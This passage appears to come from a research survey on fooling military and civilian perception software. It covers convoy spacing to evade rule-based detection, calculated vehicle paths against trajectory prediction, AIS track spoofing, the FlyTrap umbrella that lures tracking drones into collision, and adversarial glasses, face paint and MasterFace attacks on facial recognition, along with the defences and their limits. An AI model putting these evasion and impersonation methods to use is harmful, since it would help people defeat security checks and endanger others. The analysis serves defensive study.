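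To take an invented example on land, suppose a surveillance system reports a convoy when four or more vehicles travel for ten minutes, each within 100 metres of the next. A commander who knows the rule spaces the trucks 150 metres apart, and the system reports nothing. The wider spacing is only a small inconvenience. A column of 20 trucks stretches over 2,850 metres instead of 1,900, and at 40 kilometres an hour it takes about 85 seconds longer to pass.

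The defender could raise the limit to 200 metres, but would then report more innocent traffic. Suppose civilian vehicles travel at random intervals, 500 metres apart on average. About one group of four in 168 will have all three gaps under 100 metres, and about one in 28 will have all three under 200. The defender would have six times as many groups to rule out, before applying the ten-minute condition. The commander could still exceed the new limit by spacing the trucks 250 metres apart. The defender may do better to add a clue that is harder to change, such as whether all the vehicles left the same depot.

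A commander who does not know the rule would have to try different gaps on different days, guided only by the drones' unreliable reactions. A trained classifier would make this even harder, because it combines many features and has no written rule to steal.

An army could also use the rule to create false reports. If four farm lorries drive 80 metres apart for ten minutes, the system reports a convoy, so the army could send several such groups down minor roads while its real trucks, well spaced, use the main one. Each false report takes up a drone or an analyst. Uncrewed vehicles would suit the job better, because drivers would have to be willing to look like a target. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reports that deception is emerging as a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the U.S. Army's new concept of operations.

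### Calculating a misleading path

Researchers have tested calculated attacks of this kind mainly on software for self-driving cars. These cars record the positions of nearby vehicles for two or three seconds and predict where they will be over the next three to six seconds. Planning software then uses the predictions to determine whether the car should brake or steer.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) asked how wrong an autonomous vehicle's trajectory prediction could become if an attacker drove a nearby vehicle along a calculated path. Their program takes a normal recorded path and shifts its points by up to one metre, which keeps a car 1.7 metres wide inside a lane 3.7 metres wide. It then checks the new path against limits on speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes, all taken from recorded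 traffic.

If the path breaks a limit, the program replaces it with *H + θΔ*, where *θ* is the largest number between 0 and 1 that keeps the path within all the limits. It runs the prediction model on the result, measures the error, and uses the gradient to find a shift that would increase the error. It repeats these steps up to 100 times.

The team tested three models on three collections of traffic data. On average, the attacks increased the distance between predicted and actual positions by 167%, and by 150% at the last predicted moment. In 62.2% of attacks, the prediction was off by more than half a lane.

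These figures are for a single prediction. Misleading the model for longer is harder, because the same path has to cause errors in several predictions in a row. In one dataset of city traffic, the average error rose by 239% for a single prediction but by 142% over three seconds. The share of attacks that put the prediction off by more than half a lane fell from 54% to 22%.

A three-second attack could still have serious effects. In one simulated case, a car drove straight ahead beside the self-driving car, straying no more than half a metre from its original path. The model's average error to the left grew from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, so the other car seemed to be changing lanes. The self-driving car would have braked at 12 metres per second squared, harder than its software normally allows.

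An attacker without the model's weights could search for a path using only the model's outputs. This worked about as well as using the gradient, because a path has few points and the limits leave little room to move them. Attacks were weaker on models other than the one used to compute them. When the team tested a path from one model on Trajectron++, which uses more kinds of input, the error was only about 16% of the error on the original model. On a simpler model it was 61–65%.

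### Can anyone drive these paths?

In *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) tried the method of Zhang, Hu and colleagues on 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator. The resulting paths required an average acceleration of more than three times gravity and turns with a radius of less than 5 centimetres. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the simulator data included crashes, which made the limits unusually loose. But the result shows that limits taken from recorded traffic do not guarantee a path that a car can follow.

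Schumann and colleagues instead altered what a driver controls, an approach that Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, had introduced. At each time step, the program may change the acceleration *a* by up to 2 metres per second squared and the curvature of the path *κ* by up to 0.05 per metre. The new speed *v′* and heading *φ′* follow from the old ones:

*v′ = v + aΔt*

*φ′ = φ + vκΔt*

Here *Δt* is the length of a time step, and the new speed and heading give the next position. The team also wanted the car to still be able to complete its original manoeuvre, because a model that predicts no left turn is right if the driver has swerved too far to make one.

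The average error on normal paths was 0.115 metres. Attacks with drivable paths raised it to 1.03 metres, or to 0.25 metres when the car also had to complete its turn. The undrivable paths had raised it to between 3 and 4 metres. The large percentages in the earlier work may therefore overstate what an attacker could achieve on a road.

The team also designed an attack that hides a coming collision. In more than 70% of cases, the model predicted a safe path for the attacker's car when it was on course to hit the self-driving car. Before the prediction, the attacker's path differed from a normal one by only a few centimetres. The attacker then steered into the self-driving car within 1.2 seconds. The model may have failed less because of a flaw than because nobody can predict a driver who behaves normally until the last moment.

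*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs to know only whether a path caused the intended mistake. The program starts with a path that does and moves it towards the normal path in small steps, keeping only those after which the mistake remains. Sideways steps along the decision boundary help it get past dead ends. With 1,000 trials per scene, the method faked a manoeuvre in 76–81% of scenes when the model had no map, and in 41% when it had one. A map helps the model because the attacker's driving cannot change it.

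However, the program gets each yes or no by comparing the model's predicted path with the true one, so the attacker needs a copy of the model to query. Someone on the road would see only whether the self-driving car brakes, and could hardly repeat the same scene 1,000 times.

An attacker can also target the sensor instead of changing how a vehicle drives. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) interfered with a car's laser sensor so that the prediction software received a false position. The attack caused collisions in up to 63% of cases on recorded traffic data, and they also demonstrated it on a real test car.

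### What the defences achieve

Calculated paths tend to change acceleration unusually often, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues used this to detect them. Their detector caught 88% of the attacks but also flagged 27% of normal paths. If one vehicle in 1,000 were hostile, the detector would raise about 270 false alarms for each attack.

Smoothing the paths and adding random variations to the training data reduced the error under attack by 26%, but raised the error on normal paths by 11%. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) later got better results in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* by combining adversarial training with more varied training data. This improved performance under attack by 46% and reduced it on normal paths by 3%.

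*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that often requires no retraining. The software makes 20 copies of the observed path, adds random noise to each and averages the 20 predictions. This should remove much of the effect of a path tuned to exploit one narrow weakness. The table gives the average error in metres for two models, with one of the better noise settings for each case. In the first case, the team also trained the model with noise.

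| Model and traffic | Defence | Normal path | Attack of up to 0.25 m | Attack of up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | None | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | Smoothing | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | None | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | Smoothing | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Trajectron++, left turns | None | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.06 |
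| Trajectron++, left turns | Smoothing | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.02 |
| ADAPT, left turns | None | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.95 |
| ADAPT, left turns | Smoothing | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |

Smoothing protected Trajectron++ at roundabouts but hardly helped it with left turns, and it tripled the model's error on normal paths. At roundabouts, ADAPT without any defence was far more robust than Trajectron++, though it was much less accurate on normal paths. A buyer who tested the two models only on ordinary traffic would therefore have chosen the more vulnerable one.

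Testing against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore use smoothing on software that predicts where pedestrians will walk. They certify that if a change to a path is below a certain size, it can't move the prediction beyond a calculated limit.

### From cars to convoys

All of these experiments concern civilian driving software, and apart from the test car, they took place on computers. There seems to be no comparable public test of software that an army uses to read an enemy's movements. The experiments show that small changes in how someone drives a vehicle can cause a model to misread it, but the idea that an army could hide a convoy this way is an inference.

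A shift of half a metre can fake a lane change, but a surveillance radar that locates vehicles only to within 10 metres would not detect it. An army would have to change things visible from far away, such as gaps, stops and routes. It would also have to keep up the deception for hours, and in the car experiments, keeping it up for even three seconds weakened the attack.

Research on hiding a destination is closer to what an army would need. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) defines a step along a route as deceptive if the route so far makes the real destination no more likely than some other. Suppose a road leads towards both a bridge and a depot before it forks. A convoy bound for the bridge doesn't reveal its destination before the fork, and could then go a little way towards the depot before turning back. Every route has a last deceptive point, and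 close to the destination deception is no longer worthwhile.

Such a trick may not work for long. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 400 trips across a grid with five possible destinations. The paper mentions military operations as a use. After each trip, the observer's software learned the true destination and updated its model. A fixed method of deception worked well at first, but the observer soon learned to predict the destination despite it. The team's own method, which anticipates how the observer will learn, stayed effective for much longer but made the routes slightly longer. However, it received the observer's prediction after every trip, information an army would rarely get.

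### Imitating ordinary traffic

An opponent can also try to look normal. *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (2023) presents software that learns ordinary ship behaviour, and acknowledges that a criminal who imitates that behaviour perfectly would be very hard to detect.

AIS, the Automatic Identification System, is a radio system through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. Anyone with the right equipment can send false messages and so fake a track without a ship. In February 2021, AIS showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the navy confirmed that the positions were false. According to Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, the messages at first looked the same as real ones. Analysts identified them by a pattern in the messages, not by errors in the ships' apparent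 movements.

The analyst Bjorn Bergman then searched for the same pattern elsewhere. In the National Interest's *Dozens of NATO Warship Positions Near Russia Being Faked, But Why?*, he said he had found it in tracks of nearly a hundred American and European naval vessels, 15 of which he had confirmed as false. In an interview carried by the radio station KENW (2021), he said that someone had gone to "quite a bit of effort" to make the tracks plausible. Engadget reports that the false messages came only through receivers on shore, while satellites showed the real positions, and that nobody has proved who sent them. The case shows that someone can fake military movements convincingly, but not that the tracks misled a navy or its software.

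Aircraft broadcast their positions through a similar system, ADS-B. *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages* (2017) points out that ADS-B cannot confirm who is sending a message. The study's software looks for departures from a normal flight path, so it would probably accept a false aircraft that follows a normal path. Other checks compare the signal's strength or frequency with what a real aircraft would produce. *Ontology-Based Anomaly Detection for Air Traffic Control Systems* (2022) notes that these checks assume an attacker cannot completely imitate a real aircraft's messages.

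Radar measures movement directly, so it avoids the problem of false broadcasts. *A novel approach exploiting properties of convolutional neural networks* describes a border guard that does not want software based on AIS, because enemy vessels would switch AIS off and others could fake its signals. To deceive radar through movement, an opponent has to make a real vessel move in a misleading way.

The Houthis have used fishing boats as camouflage for uncrewed attack boats in the Red Sea, and some attack boats carried dummies that made them look crewed. A camera on shore may label such a boat as harmless. Reifschneider's software therefore checks whether the boat's movement, measured by radar, is usual for the type of vessel identified by the camera. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studied how much harder this check makes an attack.

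Adversarial patches on the hull were less useful than disguise. They hid the boat from the camera software in up to 29% of attempts, but a radar track with no matching camera detection would raise an alarm. No patch made the software label a hostile boat as harmless in any of the 420 configurations.

To test the movement check, Reifschneider took real tracks of harmless boats and replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack. When the attacking boats looked like pleasure craft and headed straight for the target at 15–20 knots, a limit on speed alone caught only 12% of them, while a limit on how fast they closed in on the target caught 94–95%. This is presumably because many pleasure craft travel at that speed but few head straight for a naval pier.

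With both limits, the software also flagged 4.9% of harmless boats overall and 12.3% of pleasure craft. A port with 200 pleasure craft a day would get about 25 false alarms a day from them. All the tests were simulated, with AIS tracks in place of radar, so results at a real port could differ.

An attacker who knows the limits can stay below them. From 6 nautical miles away, the approach then takes at least 31 minutes, compared with 18 minutes at 20 knots, which gives a patrol boat more time to investigate. But the attacker can also pass by like ordinary traffic and turn towards the target late, in which case the warning may come only about a minute before impact.

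## The umbrella that draws a tracking drone closer

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on drones that follow a person. The person opens an umbrella with a computed pattern on it, which makes the tracking software register the person as too far away, so the drone flies closer to restore its usual distance. Most of the attacks described so far make software miss or misread something, but this one works only if the drone keeps following. The team, at the University of California, Irvine, tested it on three drones that anyone can buy. In most flights, two came close enough to hit, and the third came within range of a net gun.

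### How the drone keeps its distance

Most camera drones of this kind do not measure the distance to the person. They keep the person the same size in the picture, using a loop that runs many times a second:

1. At the start, the user marks the person on a screen, and the software stores that part of the image as a template, along with its size.
2. In each new frame, a program called a tracker looks for the area that best matches the template. It draws a box round that area and gives it a confidence score.
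3. The control software compares the new box with the original one. If the box is off-centre, the drone turns, shifts sideways or changes height. If the box has become smaller, the drone moves forward, and if it has become larger, the drone backs away.
4. The flight controller carries out the movement, and the camera takes the next picture from the new position.

An object of size *s* at distance *d* covers *p = fs/d* pixels, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose *f* is 1,000 and a drone follows a person 1.8 metres tall from 12 metres away. The tracker's box around the person is then 150 pixels tall. When the person opens the umbrella, its pattern makes the tracker shrink the box to an area only 30 centimetres tall, which covers 25 pixels. A person would look that small from 72 metres away, so the drone flies forward until the box is 150 pixels tall again, and stops 2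 metres from the umbrella.

The final distance is therefore the starting distance times the height of the boxed area, divided by the height of the person. Xie and colleagues give essentially the same rule, but they define the box's shrinkage by area and treat it as a length in their proof. If the umbrella and the person looked equally large, a box with half the umbrella's area would bring the drone to 71% of its starting distance, not the 50% they state. The slip affects how to read their digital scores, but not the distances they measured.

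### A pattern for the whole approach

In the example, the drone stops at 2 metres because the box is the right size again. For the drone to come within half a metre, the tracker would have to end up boxing an area only 7.5 centimetres tall. As the drone approaches, the umbrella also fills more of the frame and finer details appear. RAND's patches were very sensitive to changes in size, so a pattern computed for one distance may well fail at another. If the umbrella's pattern fails partway, the tracker may return to the person or lose the target.

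Xie and colleagues therefore computed the pattern for many distances at once. They filmed people opening umbrellas in front of a drone up to 20 metres away. For each frame, a program estimates the distance and enlarges the image in steps to imitate the view from closer and closer. It lays the pattern over a 3D model of an umbrella in each enlarged image and runs the tracker. It then adjusts the pattern so that the tracker draws a small box inside the umbrella, with high confidence, at every distance. As with the turtle, the program also varies the conditions at random, including the direction the umbrella points.

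With these patterns, the tracker boxed smaller and smaller areas as the camera approached. A pattern computed without the series of distances looked like a standing person, and the box stayed on that figure.

The team first tested the patterns digitally on four trackers that it had full access to. It scored each umbrella design by its success rate, averaged over stricter and looser requirements for the size of the box and the tracker's confidence. Patterns computed for the whole approach scored 53.6% on average, simpler ones 33.9%, and an ordinary photograph of a person 36.0%. When both the person and the place were new, the full method scored 34.0% and the photograph 12.6%.

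### Carried by hand, then in flight

For the white-box test outdoors, the team built its own drone and carried it towards the umbrella instead of flying it, stopping when the box was back to its original size. They did this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. Both patterns computed for the whole approach brought the drone within half a metre every time, and the four simpler patterns never did. This is good evidence that the method solves the problem of changing distance. But because the drone was carried, the test left out wind, speed and the view from above, any of which could disrupt the tracking.

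The team then flew each of the three commercial drones ten times, without knowledge of their software. It counted a final distance of 9 metres as close enough for a net gun, and 6 metres as close enough for a known attack that shines light into a drone's cameras. The table gives the percentage of flights that ended within each distance.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m (crash) |
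|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80 |

With only ten flights, a 60% result is compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%. The evidence for the mechanism is stronger. In one flight, the Mini 4 Pro's controller showed the box on a small part of the umbrella while the drone advanced at 5 metres per second and descended at 2.5. None of the three drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten repeated tests.

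Only the umbrella with the human figure worked on the commercial drones. The team had computed its pattern on MixFormer, a transformer-based tracker, without the series of distances, so the method that succeeded in the white-box test did not produce the commercial results. That method's patterns also transferred poorly in the digital tests, scoring 4.0% on trackers other than the one used to compute them, compared with 13.1% for the simpler patterns.

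It is unclear whether the successful umbrella needed a calculated pattern. The photograph's 36.0% was well above the 13.1% for transferred patterns, even though making the photograph requires no knowledge of the tracker. The team did use the trackers to choose the best size for it. Xie and colleagues report no flights with a photograph on the umbrella. If a small picture of a person works as well as that pattern on a commercial drone, the umbrella is closer to a decoy than to an adversarial example.

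Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro avoided a crash by checking the state of its tracking. According to two DJI pages, when tracking confidence drops, the company's aircraft prompt the user to confirm the target and hover while waiting. But the geometry alone may explain the result. The tracker draws its box around a figure of fixed size, so the drone covers only a fixed share of the distance, and the same kind of pattern caused no crashes in the white-box test either. The two lighter drones started at 2 metres and approached fast, so they had little room to stop. The HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026).

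### Checks that could expose the false box

Xie and colleagues tested three published defences, designed mainly for self-driving cars. One of them, PercepGuard, examines how the box changes over ten frames and raises an alarm if it doesn't change as a pedestrian's would. It detected 60.7% of the attacks, but only 2.8% after the team recomputed the patterns so that the box kept a person's proportions.

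VOGUES also looks for a human body in a plausible pose. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4% when the team computed patterns to evade it. An ordinary umbrella also set it off 66.3% of the time, so it would be nearly useless in the rain. VisionGuard looks for abnormal drone movements. It missed the attack at every setting in a small simulation because the drone approached as smoothly as it would in normal following. In all these tests the attacker knew the tracker, an advantage the team did not have against the commercial drones.

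Bell (2026) reports in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* that the team told DJI and HoverAir about the problem. DroneXL asked DJI for comment, but its article records no reply, and neither Bell nor the study mentions a fix. DroneXL suggests that drones should check the camera against GPS, motion or depth sensors before they act, but thinks this would be hard on light consumer models.

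Some drones could make a rough check without any new sensor. A drone 6 metres up and 12 metres from a person looks down at 30 degrees. If the person were really 72 metres away, the angle would be about 5 degrees. On flat ground, software could therefore use the drone's height and camera tilt to detect that the small box is wrong. Hills and rooftops would make the check less reliable.

### Steering instead of hiding

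Many attacks try to make a tracker lose its target. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026), for example, adds a faint change to the video and counts a large drop in tracking accuracy as a success. But an operator can select a lost target again. The umbrella attack instead needs the tracker's confidence score to stay high, because the control software may ignore a box with a low score.

The opponent also needs the drone to correct its distance promptly and in the same way every time. A drone that responded slowly or erratically would be harder to steer, but it would also be worse at following people. Besides escaping the drone, an army that captures it may be able to extract its tracker and compute the next pattern with full knowledge of how the tracker works.

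Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) had already tried to steer a drone along a chosen path. In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, they used a second drone to carry two printed patterns in front of a very small drone that follows people. Changing which pattern was shown and where could make the small drone's software report a person in a false position. This was a white-box attack. With a person also in view, the small drone strayed an average of 0.34 metres from the path the team had chosen, compared with 0.57 metres when it followed the person with no attack. The gain is modest for a path only about a metre wide, and the person's own route accounted for part of it.

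An attacker can also exploit the loop that keeps the camera steady. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses sound at a frequency that makes the gyroscope in the camera mount vibrate. The mount turns the camera to correct a movement that never happened, and the view drifts until the tracker switches to someone standing nearby. An industrial-grade commercial drone switched targets in 60% of test flights and lost its target in another 20%.

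In those flights, though, the team had attached the sound source to the drone, which hovered at about 5 metres. When the source wasn't attached, the attack worked only on a bench, with a loudspeaker about 10 centimetres from the mount. In simulation, the attack was less effective at faster frame rates and, when the targets were pedestrians, at greater heights. Trackers with extra protection against lookalikes or camera shake switched targets more often than the basic versions, because the protection kept them tracking something, often the wrong person, when they would otherwise have lost the target.

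### What would limit the attack on a military drone

Bell reports that a similar attack could hamper drones on border patrol, but the flights tested only consumer models at 12 metres or less. In phone footage, the umbrellas worked at up to 20 metres, and some at 30 or 40. Xie and colleagues mention a police drone with a zoom camera that can read a number plate from about 250 metres. A zoom lens could make up for the pixels lost at that distance, but the drone would still close only the same share of the distance. A fixed figure that brings a drone from 12 metres to 2 would bring one from 250 metres to about 42, far out of reach of a net gun.

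The person also has to notice the drone and point the umbrella at it. In simulation, the pattern still worked when aimed about 10 degrees off but worked much less well at 30, so one umbrella could not work against two drones in different directions. In a survey of 200 Americans, only 10 chose the patterned umbrella as the most suspicious of nine. Soldiers watching a drone's video would probably be more suspicious of someone who aims an umbrella at the camera.

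The attack depends on the drone flying closer when the box shrinks. If the drone zooms in instead, the umbrella changes the picture but not the drone's position. A drone that circles at a set height, or measures distance with a laser or radar, does not need the box's size to judge its position. Even a drone that relies on its camera could have a minimum distance, such as 50 metres, that the tracker cannot override.

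The umbrella would put a person targeted by an attack drone in more danger, because it would draw the drone closer. To protect that person, the pattern would have to be somewhere else and draw the tracker away, as a decoy does.

The attack is most plausible against small commercial drones that soldiers use to follow people at short range. An enemy can buy the same model and test umbrellas on it until one works, without seeing the software.

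## Altered faces against facial recognition

Armed forces use facial recognition software to pick out wanted people at checkpoints and to identify the dead. Someone who wants to evade the software or pass for another person can alter their face.

### From a face to a similarity score

Facial recognition software first finds the face in a picture and lines it up. A neural network then turns the face into a template, which is a list of numbers, usually several hundred. Training adjusts the network so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists.

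According to *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026), many leading systems scale every template to length 1. To compare two templates, they multiply their corresponding numbers and add the products, which gives a similarity between −1 and 1. If templates had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) would have a similarity of zero. The software reports a match when the similarity is above a threshold.

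A phone or a locked gate checks one claimed identity, so it compares the face with a single stored template. A camera system looking for wanted people compares each face with everyone on a list, and each extra name adds another chance of a false match. Suppose two strangers match by accident once in 100,000 comparisons. A gate would then admit about one impostor in 100,000, but a search of a list of 10,000 people would wrongly flag about one passer-by in ten.

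### Two ways to cross the threshold

In an invented example, a facial recognition system reports a match when the similarity between a face and a record exceeds 0.60. A wanted man normally scores 0.82 against his own record. In an evasion attack, altered spectacles lower that score to 0.41, so the system no longer recognises him. In an impersonation attack, a different pair raises his score against an officer's record from 0.15 to 0.67, so the system misidentifies him as the officer.

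Impersonation is usually harder than evasion. To evade, the man has to lower his match score by just over 0.22, and his template can move in any direction. To impersonate the officer, he has to raise his score against the officer's record by more than 0.45, and only a few of the possible changes bring his template closer to that record. If he is on the same list himself, he may also have to lower the score against his own record, or the software could report him under his real name.

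Raising the threshold to 0.70 would stop the impersonation, but the man would then need to lower his match score by only 0.12 to evade recognition. Adjusting the threshold alone therefore cannot prevent both attacks.

### The spectacles experiment

In 2016, *Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, showed that printed spectacle frames could help a wearer evade facial recognition or impersonate someone else. The team first changed the whole face in the image file, which worked every time but altered each pixel by only 1.7 brightness steps on average. Printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, so they instead put stronger colours on a pair of frames, which covered about 6.5% of the picture.

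A program pasted the frames onto a set of photographs of the wearer and used the gradient to adjust the frames' colours. At each step it shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because glasses slip when worn. It also penalised speckle and unprintable colours, as the Adelaide team later did for its roof patches. The calculation could take over four hours on a laptop, and printing a pair cost about 22 cents.

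Three of the researchers wore the frames against two networks, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. These networks assigned a probability to each known person instead of comparing templates, and the team had full access to both. In five of the six evasion tests, the network misidentified the wearer in 97–100% of the pictures. In the sixth, the frames failed completely at first, perhaps because the wearer was the only person with glasses in the training pictures, but larger frames succeeded 80% of the time.

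Impersonation results varied much more. The table shows the percentage of pictures that the network classified as the chosen target, first without a threshold and then with a minimum probability of 0.85 or 0.90.

| People known to the network | Wearer | Target | No threshold | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | Milla Jovovich | 88 | 48 |
| 10 | B | Wearer C | 88 | 75 |
| 10 | C | Clive Owen | 16 | 0 |
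| 143 | A | John Malkovich | 100 | 100 |
| 143 | B | Colin Powell | 16 | 0 |
| 143 | C | Carson Daly | 100 | 100 |

A wearer might impersonate one target perfectly but fail completely with another. The threshold stopped the two weakest attempts but did not affect two others, and the networks still accepted about 92% of genuine pictures.

The team took all the pictures in a room without outside windows, with the wearer at a fixed distance and with a neutral expression. Nobody wore plain or randomly coloured frames for comparison, which matters because randomly coloured glasses were enough to evade Face++, a commercial service, in several pictures. The team also impersonated four chosen targets on Face++ without seeing its software, using an average of 25 to 134 queries. That test altered only image files, and the service distinguished among only ten people.

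### Hats, make-up and light

The first spectacle frames designed to fool facial recognition software were rather garish. In *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues trained a network to produce designs that fool the software and look like real spectacles.

Other researchers have tried covering a larger area or using items that people have a plausible reason to wear. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) surveys stickers on hats, eye shadow, patterned medical masks and bandages. It also describes projectors that cast a computed pattern onto the face. The pattern can change from moment to moment, but the equipment would be hard to use on the move.

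Many cameras register infrared light, which people cannot see. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes a small infrared light source that bystanders cannot notice. In over 70% of cases tested on a large collection of faces, the researchers found an adversarial pattern that infrared light could produce. The figure counts successful calculations, and evading recognition by a real camera is harder.

### Results against current systems

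The trial most relevant to an army is *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), which the Luxembourg Army funded. The researchers wanted a pattern that anyone could paint on any face in 5 to 10 minutes. They limited the design to broad stripes or chevrons, computed the width, angle and colours using one model, and tested the results on ten models. They then painted 20 people and took 1,120 photographs, including some of faces with no paint or a random pattern.

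Without paint, the models correctly matched an average of 99.5% of pictures of the same person. A random pattern lowered this to 94.9%, and the best computed one to 80.2%. With that pattern, two versions of FaceNet, an older network, fell to 49% and 55%, but all three transformer models stayed above 90%, including the one used to compute the pattern.

In AI-generated pictures of painted faces, the same pattern had cut the average to 26%. Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede that their simulation overstates the effect. However, they photographed each person on a single day in steady light, which makes recognition easy. A checkpoint that compares a dusty face with an old identity photograph starts from a lower similarity, so the paint might have a larger effect there. Several participants' phones also failed to unlock, presumably because phones use a strict threshold.

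In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial camera without access to its software. They computed patterns using three public models, displayed them on a phone, and had five volunteers hold the phone near their mouths. The camera failed to identify the volunteer in 48% of trials with one version of the method and 56% with another, compared with 24–28% for three earlier attacks displayed the same way. A black, white or random screen did not prevent recognition, so the computed patterns seem to have mattered, though five people are a small sample. Holding a phone over half the face would also look suspicious to a guard.

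Attacks that transfer between public models are easier to demonstrate. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that a patch computed on ArcFace, a widely used model, also deceived FaceNet. The physical test involved ten people indoors and did not include a commercial system. Knowing the target's design may help an attacker more here than in RAND's experiment, where it helped about as much as knowing the training data. *FACESEC*, a comparison of five face recognition systems, found that knowing the design mattered significantly more than knowing the training data.

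Software that searches a list for a matching face is also vulnerable, at least to an attacker with a copy of the model. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026), a score for how well the software retrieved the right person fell from 90% to 0.4% with a computed patch and to 5% with a natural-looking one. A random patch reduced it to 75%. When the researchers made the patch three times smaller, the score fell only to 60%, so a discreet patch would be much less effective.

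Paik and colleagues found an impersonation attack on recognition systems that run on a commercial service. Many systems use Amazon's Rekognition or a similar service, and anyone can buy access to the same one. The attacker submits pairs of photographs and converts the scores into a table of similarities, *S*. This table equals *AᵀA*, where the columns of *A* are the hidden templates. Splitting *S* into *LᵀL* gives a set of templates *L* that differs from the real one only by a rotation. Since a rotation leaves every similarity unchanged, the attacker can use *L* to find the points that lie close to as many faces as possible, then reconstruct faces that produce those points.

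Within 30 attempts, these faces succeeded up to 9.5 times as often as an ordinary stranger's would, and the fees were at most $100. The absolute risk at a gate remains small. If a stranger matches once in 100,000 attempts, a stranger given 30 attempts would get in about 0.03% of the time, and one of these faces would get in less than 0.3% of the time. A system that admits anyone on a long staff list would be easier to enter, because the face needs to match only one person on the list.

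### Where armed forces use it

In March 2022, Ukraine's defence ministry began using Clearview AI, an American service that searches photographs from the web. A minister confirmed that Ukraine was using it to identify dead Russian soldiers, according to Reuters' *Ukraine uses facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers, minister says* (2022). The Kyiv Independent listed checkpoints among the intended uses and reported that about 2 billion of the service's 10 billion photographs came from the Russian social network VKontakte.

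IAPP's *Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers could backfire* (2022) reports that by April, Ukraine said it had scanned more than 8,600 dead soldiers and contacted 582 families. TIME's *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* later put the total at more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials, with over 1,500 people in 18 Ukrainian agencies using the software. None of these counts comes with an error rate.

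Most public knowledge of Israel's facial recognition programme in Gaza comes from officers and soldiers who spoke to the New York Times, whose report is partly reproduced on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site. The army first searched for hostages, then for people with ties to Hamas and other armed groups, using software from the Israeli company Corsight together with Google Photos. According to the AI Incident Database, the army set up cameras at checkpoints on the main roads south.

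Corsight has boasted that it can identify people with less than half of the face visible, ITC.ua reports. Soldiers told the Times that the software made mistakes when footage was grainy or something obscured the face. The company's claim may hold for good photographs, but the soldiers' experience is better evidence of how the software performs at a checkpoint.

In 2026, American special forces began receiving a kit that records faces, irises, fingerprints and voices (Terrill, 2026, *SOCOM begins fielding new battlefield biometrics system*). The US Air Force has paid $729,056 for facial recognition on small drones intended for special operations and reconnaissance. Fudzilla's article, which quotes the contract, suggests that such drones do not usually carry weapons.

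### Does any weapon select people by face?

There is no solid public evidence that an army has fielded a weapon with facial recognition. The oldest candidate is the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone that a UN report placed in the Libyan civil war. Biometric Update says only that the drone "apparently" had facial recognition and that the technology "may have been used".

DroneXL (2026) reports that in Ukraine, the founder of the drone maker X-Drone described experiments with software that could identify and then kill specific people. In May 2026, a claim that Ukrainian drones already used facial recognition circulated alongside videos on Russian social media. Chase Tactical, an equipment seller, states the claim as fact in the title of its post, *Ukraine Deploys AI Drones with Facial Recognition and Heat Signature Targeting*, but then says that Ukraine has not confirmed it.

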